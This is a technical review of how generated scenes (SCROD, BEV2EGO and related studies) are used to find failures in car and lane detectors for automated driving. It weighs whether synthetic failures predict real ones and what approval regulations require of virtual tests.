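For SCROD's main comparison, Boreiko and colleagues placed one car on a plain background in one of 11 colours and redrew the car with 16 seeds. The table gives the average error rates of five detectors, followed by some of the worst combinations.

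| Car, angle and background | YOLOv5n | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all combinations | 59% | 30% | 27% | 17% | 7% |
| Black sports car, −90°, blue, several sizes | 98% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 83% |
| Sports car in any colour, −50°, grey, reduced by a factor of 6 | 70% | 50% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Yellow sports car, 0°, grey, reduced by a factor of 2 | 94% | 31% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
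| Pink smart car, −90°, any background, reduced by a factor of 2 | 100% | 100% | 19% | 55% | 38% |
| Sedan in any colour, 0°, blue, reduced by a factor of 6 | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YOLOv5x6 recognised the car in 93% of the generated images, so nearly all of them must show a recognisable car. Poor image generation therefore can't explain most of the other four detectors' errors. The individual rows make the detectors look more different than they are, because Boreiko and colleagues looked for combinations on which one detector did much worse than others.

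YOLOv5n wrongly labelled the sedans on blue "airplane", and Faster R-CNN gave the same label to the sports cars on grey. A small object surrounded by plain blue or grey looks like something in the sky, and the detectors may have learned to use that cue from everyday photographs. Boreiko and colleagues did not test this explanation. In one of their images, Faster R-CNN recognised the sports car after they made it larger and changed the background from grey to black, but they changed both at once, so the example doesn't show which change mattered.

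### Errors that a small change removes

SCROD's errors often occurred only in a narrow range of conditions. In the following examples, the scene backgrounds are generated, and the 16 seeds change only the surroundings.

| Detector and scene | Wrong label | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, purple SUV on a foggy beach | Bus, 16 of 16 | Image reduced by a factor of 2 instead of 4.5 | Car in 13 of 16 |
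| FCOS, purple coupe on a foggy street | Suitcase, 16 of 16 | Angle of −70° instead of −80° | Car in 16 of 16 |
| RetinaNet, orange smart car on a rainy lawn | Truck or bus, 16 of 16 | Black paint | Corrected |
| RetinaNet, pink coupe in a city | Bus, 15 of 16 | Black paint | Corrected |

Faster R-CNN made no errors on the four original scenes. FCOS failed on every image of the orange smart car and the pink coupe, and RetinaNet also made errors on these cars.

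How serious such an error is depends on which attribute has to change to correct it. The purple SUV is 2.25 times as large in the images that FCOS mostly gets right. A real car would grow by that much as the test vehicle approached from, say, 90 metres to 40, which takes 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h if the other car is stationary. An error that depends on size or angle may therefore end as the test vehicle gets closer, though perhaps too late, while one that depends on paint could last as long as the car is in view.

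Another method produced failures that seem less sensitive to changes in the scene. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) kept a photographed vehicle fixed and generated new surroundings, adjusting the generator's noise at each denoising step to increase the detector's error. Only 6.58% of the images caused a failure. In the examples they show, the failure remained after they repainted the car red or blue, or changed the season to winter. The car's colour may have made little difference because they had optimised the background to cause the error. But a few selected images, whether theirs or SCROD's, can't establish how often such failures survive a change.

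### Two cars at a crossroads

For BEV2EGO, Boreiko and colleagues tested ten models on the 1,200 two-car scenes. RT-DETR is a fast transformer-based detector descended from DETR. OneFormer and Mask2Former are segmentation models, which assign every pixel to an object or surface, so the researchers drew the tightest box around each region labelled as a car. Both models were trained on Cityscapes street images and have no COCO score. Higher mAP and lower Mean Median Score (MMS) indicate better performance.

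| Model | COCO mAP | COCO mAP at IoU 0.5 | MMS, all thresholds | MMS at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFormer | – | – | 40.3 | 8.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 67.4 | 34.0 | 11.2 |
| Mask2Former | – | – | 47.4 | 14.7 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 70.6 | 35.8 | 17.6 |
| RT-DETR-x | 54.0 | 72.0 | 35.5 | 17.9 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 72.0 | 46.3 | 31.5 |
| YOLOv8x | 52.8 | 69.9 | 46.3 | 32.6 |
| YOLOv5x | 49.8 | 68.2 | 47.5 | 33.1 |
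| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 45.2 | 64.5 | 49.5 |

YOLOv5x6 has the highest mAP, but its MMS at an IoU of 0.5 is almost three times that of Faster R-CNN. Boreiko and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on average-case scores alone. For the eight detectors trained on COCO, the rank correlation between mAP and MMS at an IoU of 0.5 is only 0.48, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

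However, the disagreement is entirely between families of detectors. The five YOLO models come in the same order on both measures, and the two RT-DETR models are nearly tied on MMS. If mAP failed to predict how detectors perform on these scenes, the order should change within the YOLO family too. Something the YOLO models share must raise their MMS, possibly the level of their confidence scores.

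The two models trained on driving images did well at an IoU of 0.5 but much worse over all thresholds. Their boxes often seem to be in roughly the right place but not to fit closely, perhaps because a few wrongly labelled pixels can stretch a box drawn around a region. The two models also differ from the other eight in design, so their results can't be attributed to the driving images alone. Mask2Former's scores were lowest in city scenes for four of the five car types, although it was trained on Cityscapes, which consists of city streets.

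### Occlusion

The published examples show that a detector can suddenly miss a partly hidden car when slightly more of it is covered. In a forest scene, YOLOv5n detected a blue coupe behind a red sports car with 32% confidence. When the red car covered slightly more of the coupe, the confidence fell to zero. YOLOv5x6 had no difficulty with this scene.

In a snowy street scene only 170 pixels wide, YOLOv5x6 labelled a partly hidden sports car a boat, while RT-DETR-l recognised it. Faster R-CNN made the same mistake with a black sports car behind a green SUV near a lake, but YOLOv5x6 identified that car correctly. Reducing the overlap helped Faster R-CNN, but so did changing the car's colour while leaving it partly hidden. In other scenes, Boreiko and colleagues removed errors by changing a car from pink to red or from white to grey, or by raising the image resolution from 128 pixels to 256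 or 512.

In these examples, occlusion often acts together with other attributes. When half a car is hidden, detection depends more on the visible half, and an unhelpful colour or a coarse image may then be enough to cause a failure. The examples can't show how common this is because the researchers picked them from the worst results.

### Car type, colour, background and angle

Sports cars had the worst MMS at an IoU of 0.5 for eight of the ten models. For YOLOv5x6, the score was 36.1 for sports cars and 25.0 for coupes. These two kinds of car are similar, so the large gap may reflect the particular cars that Boreiko and colleagues cut out, or how well the generator rotated them, more than any general difficulty with detecting sports cars.

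Boreiko and colleagues repeated the test with three enlarged cars, two driving one behind the other in the same lane and the third driving the opposite way in another lane. They report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the detectors' order in these scenes and in the two-car scenes. The overall scores they list for the ten models give a higher correlation, about 0.98, both at an IoU of 0.5 and over all thresholds. Either way, the detectors rank similarly in the two layouts.

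The ranking of car types by difficulty is less stable. Smart cars were the hardest or second-hardest type for nine of the ten models in the two-car scenes, but the easiest or second-easiest for nine of the ten in the three-car scenes. Coupes were among the two easiest types for every model in both sets of scenes. A tester could therefore report with some confidence that coupes in these images are easy to detect, but would need many more scenes to make any claim about smart cars.

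Colour had a moderate effect. Averaged over the ten models and five car types, the MMS was 30.3 for white cars, 28.5 for black, 22.4 for grey and 22.0 for blue. But the effect of a colour depended on the type of car. Black sports cars had the highest average of all 55 combinations of colour and type, at 39.8, while black SUVs scored 21.8, close to the average for SUVs of all colours. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that no colour is best or worst for every type.

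Colour effects also differed between detectors of the same family, so colour results from one model can't be assumed to hold for another. The small model, YOLOv5n, did 8 to 14 points better on red sedans, sports cars, smart cars and SUVs than on those types overall. The large model, YOLOv5x6, did no better on red cars of any of these types, and did about 7 points worse on red SUVs.

The background mattered less. With equal weight for each car type, average scores ran from 23.9 near a lake, the easiest setting, to 28.6 on a highway, the hardest. This order is surprising because a highway is the most ordinary place for a car, but the difference may be chance. Each background has about 400 cars, so if scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across cars, the difference between two backgrounds has a standard error of at least 2 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of six backgrounds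 also tends to be larger than the gap between two picked at random.

The clearest result for angle is that all but one of the models had their highest SUV scores between 80° and 100°, where the SUV is seen from the front or rear. SCROD's black sports car at −90°, on which all five detectors failed, was also seen end-on. The generator has to fill in most of what these views show. But Boreiko and colleagues observe that OneFormer and Mask2Former seem to detect the SUVs almost perfectly. If so, the SUV pictures are recognisable, and the other models' difficulty may come from their training. Nobody has made the same check for the black sports car.

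### Why the two studies rank the detectors differently

Three detectors appear in both studies. SCROD ranks YOLOv5x6 first, Faster R-CNN second and YOLOv5n last, which is also their order by COCO mAP. BEV2EGO puts Faster R-CNN ahead of YOLOv5x6. This is the same reversal as the one between mAP and MMS, so one explanation might cover both. The four explanations that follow are inferences, because Boreiko and colleagues did not test them.

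SCROD counts wrong and missing labels, while MMS depends on raw confidence, which different detector designs use differently. If YOLOv5x6 labelled every car correctly with a confidence of 0.69, its error rate would be zero and its MMS 31. The actual scores correspond to average median confidences of 0.685 for YOLOv5x6 and 0.888 for Faster R-CNN. If both detectors found equally many cars, 23% lower confidences from YOLOv5x6 would account for the whole gap. A difference in how designs use confidence would also fit the agreement between mAP and MMS within the YOLO family. A researcher could easily test this explanation by calculating SCROD's error rate on BEV2EGO's existing images.

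SCROD's averages come from scenes with plain-coloured backgrounds, and BEV2EGO's come from generated scenes. If Faster R-CNN mistakes a plain background for sky, SCROD's test would penalise it for a situation that never occurs on a road, and a generated street would remove the problem. Faster R-CNN's perfect results on the four scenes with generated backgrounds are consistent with this, but Boreiko and colleagues chose those scenes to show the errors of other detectors.

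Cars are often occluded in BEV2EGO but never in SCROD. The YOLO models delete overlapping boxes, which could make them miss a car behind another. But Faster R-CNN also deletes them and had the best score of the eight COCO detectors, so this step alone is a poor explanation for the gap. Comparing the detectors on only fully visible cars would show whether the gap depends on occlusion.

YOLOv5x6 was trained on images 1,280 pixels wide, while BEV2EGO's images are between 128 and 512 pixels. This difference could explain some individual failures, such as the "boat" in the 170-pixel image, but it is unlikely to explain the ranking. YOLOv5x and YOLOv8x were trained on smaller images and scored about the same as YOLOv5x6. YOLOv5x6's score at an IoU of 0.5 was almost unchanged, at 31.7, in the three-car scenes, where the cars were larger. SCROD also shrank its images, by a factor of 6 in some cases,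 and YOLOv5x6 did best there.

The difference in measures looks like the main cause, and the plain backgrounds probably add to it. Until someone rescores the images, BEV2EGO's result is weak evidence that Faster R-CNN would miss fewer cars than YOLOv5x6, though it does show that Faster R-CNN reports cars in these scenes with higher confidence.

### Shared failures and failures of one detector

When only one detector fails, the fault is more likely to lie in that detector than in the picture. FCOS's suitcase error is one example. Another is RetinaNet's failure on every yellow sports car, when Faster R-CNN recognised them all. If such a failure persists with a new drawing of the car, a developer can reasonably investigate it as a gap in what the model has learned.

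When every detector fails on the same object, the object may be badly drawn, or the detectors may share a gap in their training data. SCROD's five detectors all failed on the black sports car, but all were trained on COCO, so either cause is possible.

BEV2EGO reports a less extreme case, in which all ten models did worse than their own averages on white sedans and on black sports cars. Faster R-CNN scored 28.2 on white sedans (higher is worse), 17 points above its average and slightly more than the 15 points needed for significance after correcting for 55 comparisons. Gaps in COCO can't fully explain this, because the two models trained on Cityscapes show the same pattern. But the agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because the models were all tested on the same 44 or so white sedans. If those cars happened to be unusually well hidden or badly drawn,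 every model would do worse on them. Settling whether the problem is real would take new scenes with white sedans, because more detectors run on the old scenes would be tested on the same cars.

### Tests of newer detectors

All the models in the two studies date from 2023 or earlier. No published study found so far tests detectors from 2025 or 2026, such as YOLO26, on a comparable grid of car types, colours, angles and positions. The closest recent comparisons vary other factors.

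Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested detectors that search for whatever a text prompt describes. They began with 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a collection of street scenes with small obstacles, and replaced the obstacle in each with generated objects. To get unusual objects, they combined random dictionary words in the generator's prompt. They removed failed images by hand, which left 3,539. The table shows how many objects two of the detectors missed at a minimum confidence of 0.1.

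| Detector and its prompt | Real objects missed | Generated objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 14% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO, "something on the street" | 44% | 54% |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 26% | 49% |
| YOLO-World, "object" | 88% | 89% |

The wording of the prompt made more difference than the choice between these two detectors. Testers of such models have to vary the wording as an extra attribute, which was unnecessary in SCROD and BEV2EGO. Grounding DINO had low miss rates but also produced about ten unmatched boxes per image, though many of these may surround real objects that the dataset does not label.

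Mütze and colleagues then generated 2,000 images of each of several scenes, with random objects at random places on the road. The misses clustered in certain parts of the image even when the team generated only robots, so the kind of object could not be the reason. The blind spots differed between scenes, models and prompts. One weakness is that the region for the new object was always 100 by 130 pixels, which makes an object far down the road unnaturally large. Even so, the result suggests a gap in the BEV2EGO analysis, because Boreiko and colleagues varied the position of every car but did not break down their scores by position.

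In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared detectors that find vehicles in aerial images. They trained three designs on each of three real datasets, then tested the resulting nine models on 5,453 images of nine types of scene, generated with Google's Imagen 3. All nine models were weak on urban scenes, seven on industrial scenes and two on deserts.

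The ranking of the detector designs depended on the training data. The figures are average precision at an IoU of 0.5 over all the generated images.

| Training data | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTAv2 | 93.8% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| LINZ | 87.7% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| UGRC | 80.9% | 94.2% | 81.6% |

Faster R-CNN came first with one dataset and last with the other two. A stress test therefore compares particular trained models. BEV2EGO's results for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5x6 are weak evidence of how the two designs would compare if a carmaker trained both on its own recordings.

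### Retraining on the failures

Knowing where a detector fails is most useful if the developer can then fix it. Boreiko et al. and Mütze et al. both leave using the errors in training to future work. No experiment found so far covers the whole process for driving: discovering a failure on generated scenes, retraining the detector, and showing that the failure no longer occurs on real photographs. Two works cover different parts of this process.

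Panev and colleagues collected about 2,000 real aerial images for each type of scene where detectors had done poorly in their test. The images came from Miami, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and the researchers added the relevant ones to the training data. Average precision rose in all nine cases, by between 0.9 and 13.4 points. When they instead added the same number of random images from other datasets to DOTAv2, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 became worse on most types of scene. This is good evidence that using the test results to choose images helped. However, the gains were measured on generated images, with the same test that was used to find the weaknesses, so they don't show whether the models improved as much on images of real cities.

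The evidence on real images comes from *SynthDrive* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which built 3D models of rare objects from single pictures and inserted them into real driving scenes. Adding these scenes to the training data of an FCOS detector raised its average precision on real test images from 24.3% to 27.4% for A-frame road signs and from 72.4% to 76.5% for warning tripods. In a separate test with the 3D detector BEVFormer, the score for motorcycles rose from 36.1% to 40.5%, but the score for construction vehicles did not improve. Chen and colleagues chose the objects in advance, without a stress test. The gains are modest, and at 27.4% the detector still handles A-frame signs badly.

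Both results concern broad categories, such as urban scenes or motorcycles. SCROD's errors are much narrower, and retraining might affect them differently. A detector retrained on many purple coupes at −80° could learn to recognise that view and still fail at −85°, or on a violet hatchback. It could also learn patterns specific to the image generator. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), a study of training vehicle detectors with edited images, warns that a detector can learn misleading features from faults in generated images. It filters out images with invented vehicles, distorted outlines or merged objects, and compares training with and without this filter.

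To test a repair convincingly, researchers would split the discovered failures into two halves and retrain the detector on generated images of one half. They would retrain a control detector on the same number of generated images chosen at random. They would then test both detectors on new generated images of the trained combinations, on similar angles and colours, on the held-back half, and on real photographs to check for new errors. For a few combinations, they could also hire the cars and photograph them. If the retrained detector recognised the generated purple coupe but still classified the real one as a suitcase, retraining would have improved its test results without making it safer.

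## Whether a failure on a synthetic scene predicts a failure on the road

If a detector misses a car in a generated scene, it may be weak on that scene's combination of attributes, or the generator may have drawn the car badly, or the recorded bounding box may no longer fit the image. Retraining the detector in response to a badly drawn car would not improve safety on the road.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a detector's behaviour on synthetic images and on matching real ones. It can look small when measured by overall failure rate and large when measured scene by scene. Suppose a tester photographs 100 scenes and generates a synthetic copy of each, and the detector fails on ten photographs and ten copies, so the failure rates are equal. If eight of the ten failed copies match failed photographs, a failure on a copy predicts a failure on the photograph 80% of the time. If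 only one does, the figure is 10%, which is no better than picking a scene at random.

The table lists five things that can agree between synthetic and real images. Agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others.

| What agrees | What a tester can conclude | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of realism | The pictures have no obvious faults | The detector's output |
| A detector's average score | The synthetic test is about as hard as the real one | Which scenes the detector fails on |
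| The ranking of several detectors | Which detector to prefer | How often each one fails |
| Failures on matching scenes | A synthetic failure is a useful warning | Why the detector fails |
| The image evidence behind the output | A repair is more likely to carry over | Behaviour on other scenes |

### Errors that only one detector makes

SCROD argues that when only one detector fails on a picture, the fault probably lies in that detector. The other detectors' success shows that the car is recognisable, but it does not rule out a small flaw in the picture that affects only one detector. Detectors can rely on different parts of an image, so a smoothed edge or a misshapen wheel could affect FCOS but not Faster R-CNN.

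Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, built two models to differ in this way. They retrained two copies of a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. In the first copy's training images, the brightness of a small patch near the top left encoded the correct angle, and the road gave no useful information. In the second copy's training images, the patch was uninformative, so the copy had to keep using the road.

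The first copy's output had a correlation of 0.99 with the patch and barely depended on the road. When the researchers set the patch to show the original network's answer, both copies matched the original equally well. A generator that happened to brighten the corner containing the patch would cause errors in the first copy but probably not in the second.

With some prompts in the LostAndFound experiment by Mütze and colleagues, replacing real obstacles with generated ones hardly changed Grounding DINO's miss rate but almost doubled YOLO-World's. The generated objects were deliberately unusual, so YOLO-World may have missed more of them because of the objects themselves or because of how the generator drew them.

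A synthetic test can also miss a real weakness. ConvNeXt-B would have passed a test on PromptAttack's generated minivans, but it misclassified more than a third of the matching photographs.

### BEV2EGO's check with real cars

A full check of BEV2EGO would need photographs that match the generated scenes, with labels for each car's position, angle, colour and type. Boreiko and colleagues say that no such dataset exists, which is their main reason for developing the method. The method is therefore most useful for scenes that lack matching photographs, and its results are hardest to check on those scenes.

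They checked one attribute, occlusion. They took real images of two cars seen from the side, cut the cars out with the segmentation tool SAM, and moved one in front of the other by varying amounts. This gave 600 frames, about 100 on each of six backgrounds. They then compared how the Mean Median Score (MMS) changed with occlusion in these frames and in BEV2EGO's images. They used only the BEV2EGO cars turned by 0° to 10° or 170° to 180°, which are also seen from the side.

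To measure agreement, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If it compares two rankings of the same n detectors, the formula without ties is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. The average was 0.91 for the five detectors in the paper's main comparison and 0.66 for all ten. The paper describes the first figure as an average across occlusion rates and the second as an average over detectors, so the two calculations may differ. What follows assumes that both compare rankings of detectors.

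Swapping two adjacent detectors in a ranking of five gives a correlation of 0.90, so the two rankings were nearly identical. But these five detectors are easy to rank, because their scores at an IoU of 0.5 in the main two-car test are all at least 6 points apart.

The full set of ten includes detectors with nearly equal scores, which could easily change places. In the main test, the two RT-DETR models differ by 0.3 points and the three large YOLO models by at most 1.6. But reversing the order within both groups would lower a perfect correlation only to 0.94. If the scores on side views are similarly spaced, a correlation of 0.66 means that some detectors with clearly different scores also changed places.

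The check supports a limited claim. For partly hidden cars seen from the side, replacing generated cars with photographed ones leaves much of the ranking intact. It says little about the other attributes, for several reasons:

- **Angle:** Side views are the easiest case for the generator. Every SCROD car starts from a side photograph, so a turn of up to 10° needs few invented surfaces. FCOS's error on the purple coupe occurred at −80°, and most models had their highest SUV scores between 80° and 100°.
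- **Colour:** The photographed cars kept their own paint. The check cannot show whether black sports cars are hard to detect or merely badly drawn.
- **Background:** Six backgrounds are too few to show whether a detector really does worse on a highway than near a lake.

The comparison frames are also composites. A car pasted over another can have a hard edge and the wrong shadow, and BEV2EGO's images can have the same faults. If these faults affect detectors, results on the two sets could match closely and still be poor predictors of how a detector performs on a photograph of one car parked behind another.

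Scoring with MMS may raise the agreement further, because MMS uses raw confidence. A detector that has low confidence scores on almost any image would rank badly in both sets, even if it found as many cars as the other detectors.

A tester could improve the check with fairly little effort by parking two cars one behind the other and moving the camera sideways, which changes how much of the farther car is hidden without any cutting or pasting. Turning the cars between runs would extend the check to other angles.

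### Images that look real

Ratings of realism are easier to collect than photographs that match the synthetic scenes, but they predict a detector's score poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built LanEvil++, a lane-detection test, in the CARLA simulator (*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*). Its 94 scenes include shadows, reflections, tyre marks and other "illusions" that can hide lane markings or resemble them.

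One hundred people looked at 150 simulated and 150 real images for three seconds each and rated their naturalness on a five-point scale. The averages were almost equal, at 3.89 for the simulated images and 3.98 for the real ones. Yet the lane detector LaneATT, trained on real highway images from the TuSimple dataset, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.8 out of 100 on real test images and 48.3 on LanEvil++.

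The 48-point drop exaggerates the sim-to-real gap, because LanEvil++ is a difficult test for any model. A smaller version of LaneATT, trained on clean images from the simulator, scored only 53.8 on scenes without illusions and 43.0 on scenes with them. Fine-tuning the real-world detectors on simulated images gives a better estimate of the gap, because it adapted them to the simulator's style.

| Original training data | Score on LanEvil++ | After further training on simulated images | Gain |
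|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 48.3 | 62.9 | 14.6 |
| CULane | 56.0 | 68.4 | 12.4 |
| LLAMAS | 58.3 | 67.0 | 8.7 |

Zhang and colleagues call the gap between LanEvil++ and real data comparatively small. But the gains of 9 to 15 points are about as large as the effect the benchmark is meant to measure, since the illusions lowered F1 by an average of 10.5 points across seven lane detectors. A low score on a simulated shadow would not, by itself, show whether the shadow or the simulator caused it. The benchmark removes much of this problem by comparing each illusion with a clean version of the same simulated scene.

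Automated ratings have further weaknesses. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used six methods to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day photographs taken from a car. Three vision-language models judged whether each edit looked convincing and left the rest of the scene unchanged. On average, they accepted 94.8% of the edits by Alibaba's Qwen model and 26.3% of those by the better of two rule-based tools.

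For snow, the judges accepted 92.5% of edits by Qwen and by another model, Flux, compared with 91.7% of real snow photographs. Real snow can be light or patchy, whereas an image model prompted for snow may add plenty of it. The judges may therefore have accepted edits because they matched their idea of snow. The comparison is also uneven, because the judges saw each edit beside the original photograph but saw the real snow scenes alone.

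The judges' ratings often differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the edits from all six methods, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 75.9% of the edits and GPT-4o 72.2%. Gemini may have detected faults that the others missed. Ruck and colleagues recommend using the ratings only to rank editing methods, because the absolute acceptance rates depend heavily on the judge.

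Ruck and colleagues also compared the images using numerical features from two vision networks, CLIP and DINOv3. For darkness, the judges accepted 95.8% of the best edits, but the edits were at least 65 times as far from typical night photographs as other real night photographs were. They think the judges are more reliable here, because the features may mainly reflect overall brightness and colour. But an object detector also uses numerical features, and could react to differences that a human or a language model would ignore.

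### Equal scores on matching scenes

A more direct check runs the same model on real scenes and on synthetic versions of them. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Ge, Liu et al., 2025) reconstructed 60 recorded scenes from the Waymo driving dataset in 3D and replaced the moving cars with 3D models from a library, placed in the same positions. It then tested VAD, a driving model trained on other Waymo scenes, on about 2,000 real samples and their rendered counterparts.

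| Images | Average precision for cars |
|---|---|
| Real | 44.1 |
| Rendered, with virtual cars and no shadows | 38.4 |
| Rendered, with scanned real cars and shadows | 39.6 |

The rendered scenes kept 87% to 90% of the real score. The scanned cars did slightly better, but they also had shadows, so it is unclear how much each change helped. Ge and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss to extra false alarms, which they consider less serious than missed cars. BEV2EGO's MMS does not count false alarms, so it would show little of this kind of gap.

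Ge and colleagues tested only one model, VAD, on these pairs, so the result can't show how different models would rank. The averages also don't show whether VAD missed the same cars in both versions. Each rendered car stands where a real one stood, so a researcher could count the cars VAD missed in both versions, in only one and in neither. The library's car models may differ from the original cars in shape and colour, so the count would be a better test of failures caused by position and angle than of those caused by colour.

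Zhang and colleagues recreated four simulated LanEvil++ routes on a sand table, a tabletop model of roads, and compared 50 frames from matching positions. The results table shows LaneATT's accuracy and the score of Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving whose answers ChatGPT graded.

| Model and setting | Straight | Right turn | Mixed | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT, simulated | 72.4 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 69.8 |
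| LaneATT, physical | 70.9 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 68.4 |
| Dolphins, simulated | 74.1 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
| Dolphins, physical | 72.8 | 72.1 | 70.7 | 70.1 |

For each model, the simulated and physical scores differ by less than 2 points on every route, and the routes have the same order of difficulty in all four rows. Each route has only about a dozen frames, so some of this agreement could be luck.

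The team also drove small robots around the table, using shadows and textured patches as illusions. A robot using LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A second robot, steered by vision-language models, completed 23 runs without illusions and 4 with them. So a problem designed in a simulator can also cause failures on physical hardware. But the first robot moved at 0.2 metres per second on a tabletop, and sensitivity to strong shadows is a much broader weakness than failing on a purple coupe at one particular angle.

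### Equal outputs for different reasons

Even when a model gives the same output on a real image and its synthetic copy, it may be responding to different features in each. It might steer correctly by the lane markings in one and by a pattern in the sky in the other. If the road then changed, the two outputs could differ.

Safaei and colleagues tested whether failures on synthetic scenes predict failures on the road, using 96 real frames from the KITTI street dataset. Ten diffusion generators each produced a synthetic counterpart of every frame, working from the label map of a computer-made copy of the scene with the same camera path. The researchers tested three models, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, for a total of 2,880 comparisons between real and synthetic frames.

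To find the evidence behind an output, a program searches for a small change to the image that shifts the output by about 0.1. It minimises

loss = (new output − target output)² + w × average pixel change + λ × roughness of the new image

where w and λ set the importance of keeping the change small and the image smooth. The places that change most form a map of the decisive evidence. The program reduces each map to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and takes the mean squared difference between the real and synthetic maps. A map takes about one second to calculate on a data-centre graphics card.

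In a test on the two retrained steering networks, this method told them apart, although their outputs agreed equally well with the original's. The map placed 3.5 times as much weight on the bright patch as expected by chance for the copy that relied on the patch, and 0.7 times as much for the copy that used the road.

The rank correlations between output agreement and evidence difference were weak, and one was positive. If equal outputs usually came from equal evidence, the correlations would be strongly negative.

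| Model | Average output agreement (maximum 1) | Correlation with evidence difference |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 0.32 | +0.22 |
| Drivable area | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 |

In 14.8% of the comparisons, the synthetic image ranked well on appearance and output but badly on evidence. The expected share would be 13.5% if the evidence ranking were unrelated to the other two. Images that ranked well on appearance and output were therefore no less likely than chance to rank badly on evidence.

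Most of the synthetic frames did not reproduce the real output well, which limits what these results show about good simulators. Three of the ten generators produced badly distorted images, though the correlations stayed weak without them. The result for drivable area is the most convincing. A second method of locating the evidence, applied to separate scenes, largely agreed with the first for that model, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation was only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines, so those differences depend heavily on the method used to locate the evidence.

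None of the three models draws boxes around cars, but a tester could adapt the method to a detector by using the confidence of one box as the output. To examine FCOS's error on the purple coupe, the tester would map the evidence for "suitcase" in the generated image and in a photograph of a real purple coupe at the same angle. If FCOS also called the real car a suitcase, and the evidence lay on the same part of the body, the synthetic test would have found a fault that also occurs with the real car. If the evidence in the generated image lay along the cut-out's edge, that would suggest an artefact caused the error.

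Safaei and colleagues advise treating a large difference in such maps as a reason to review or reject a synthetic test. A small difference removes only one doubt about the test.

### How often test images are invalid

We have not yet found a published figure for the share of BEV2EGO or SCROD scenes with a wrong box or a badly drawn car, but related work gives a rough range.

| Images | Judges | Share with a problem |
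|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with outpainted surroundings (AIDOVECL), after filtering | People | 5.5% had visible faults |
| Single objects altered by HyNeA | People | 21% no longer showed the original object |
| Single objects altered by GIFTbench | People | 54% no longer showed the original object |
| Weather edits by Qwen | Three models | At least 3% of judgements found altered scene content |
| Weather edits by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 | Three models | At least 10% of judgements found altered scene content |

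The last two rows combine figures from Ruck and colleagues. The judges rejected 14.2% of GPT-Image-1's edits, and 74% of those rejections were for altered content alone. For Qwen, the figures were 5.2% and about 67%. An altered scene invalidates a detector test only if the change affects a labelled object, for example by moving or removing a car. The rates for HyNeA and GIFTbench are high partly because both programs search for images that cause failures, and destroying the object is one way to cause a failure.

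Even a low rate of invalid scenes can produce many false findings, because real systematic errors are also rare. Let d be the share of scenes on which the detector really fails, and g the share on which it fails only because the generator repeatedly spoils the picture. Then

share of findings that are real = d / (d + g)

If d is 1% and g is 0.5%, two-thirds of the findings are real. If the developer then fixes most of the errors and d falls to 0.1%, with the same generator, only one finding in six is real. A synthetic test therefore needs a better generator or more careful checking as the detector improves.

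In a test of 1,200 scenes with these values, the first detector would fail on about 18 scenes, or 162 images at nine per scene. One person could inspect those images by eye in about an hour and remove any in which cars have grown, merged or lost a wheel. Inspection can't show whether a subtle texture misled the detector, so someone would still need to check the remaining failures with redrawn cars or real photographs.

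### What approval rules ask of virtual tests

European and UN rules allow manufacturers to use virtual tests as safety evidence, but require them to show that the simulation is trustworthy. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It bases the credibility of a simulation on five properties:

- capability, or what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it
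- accuracy, or how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, including the training and experience that its users need
- fitness for purpose, or how well it suits the system under test and the conditions in which that system will drive

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, similarly requires the manufacturer to show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

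The requirement to validate a tool for each kind of scenario would matter most for BEV2EGO. A manufacturer could cite the 600 composite frames as limited support for results on partly hidden cars seen from the side, but would need a separate comparison with photographs of black sports cars seen from behind to use a result about those.
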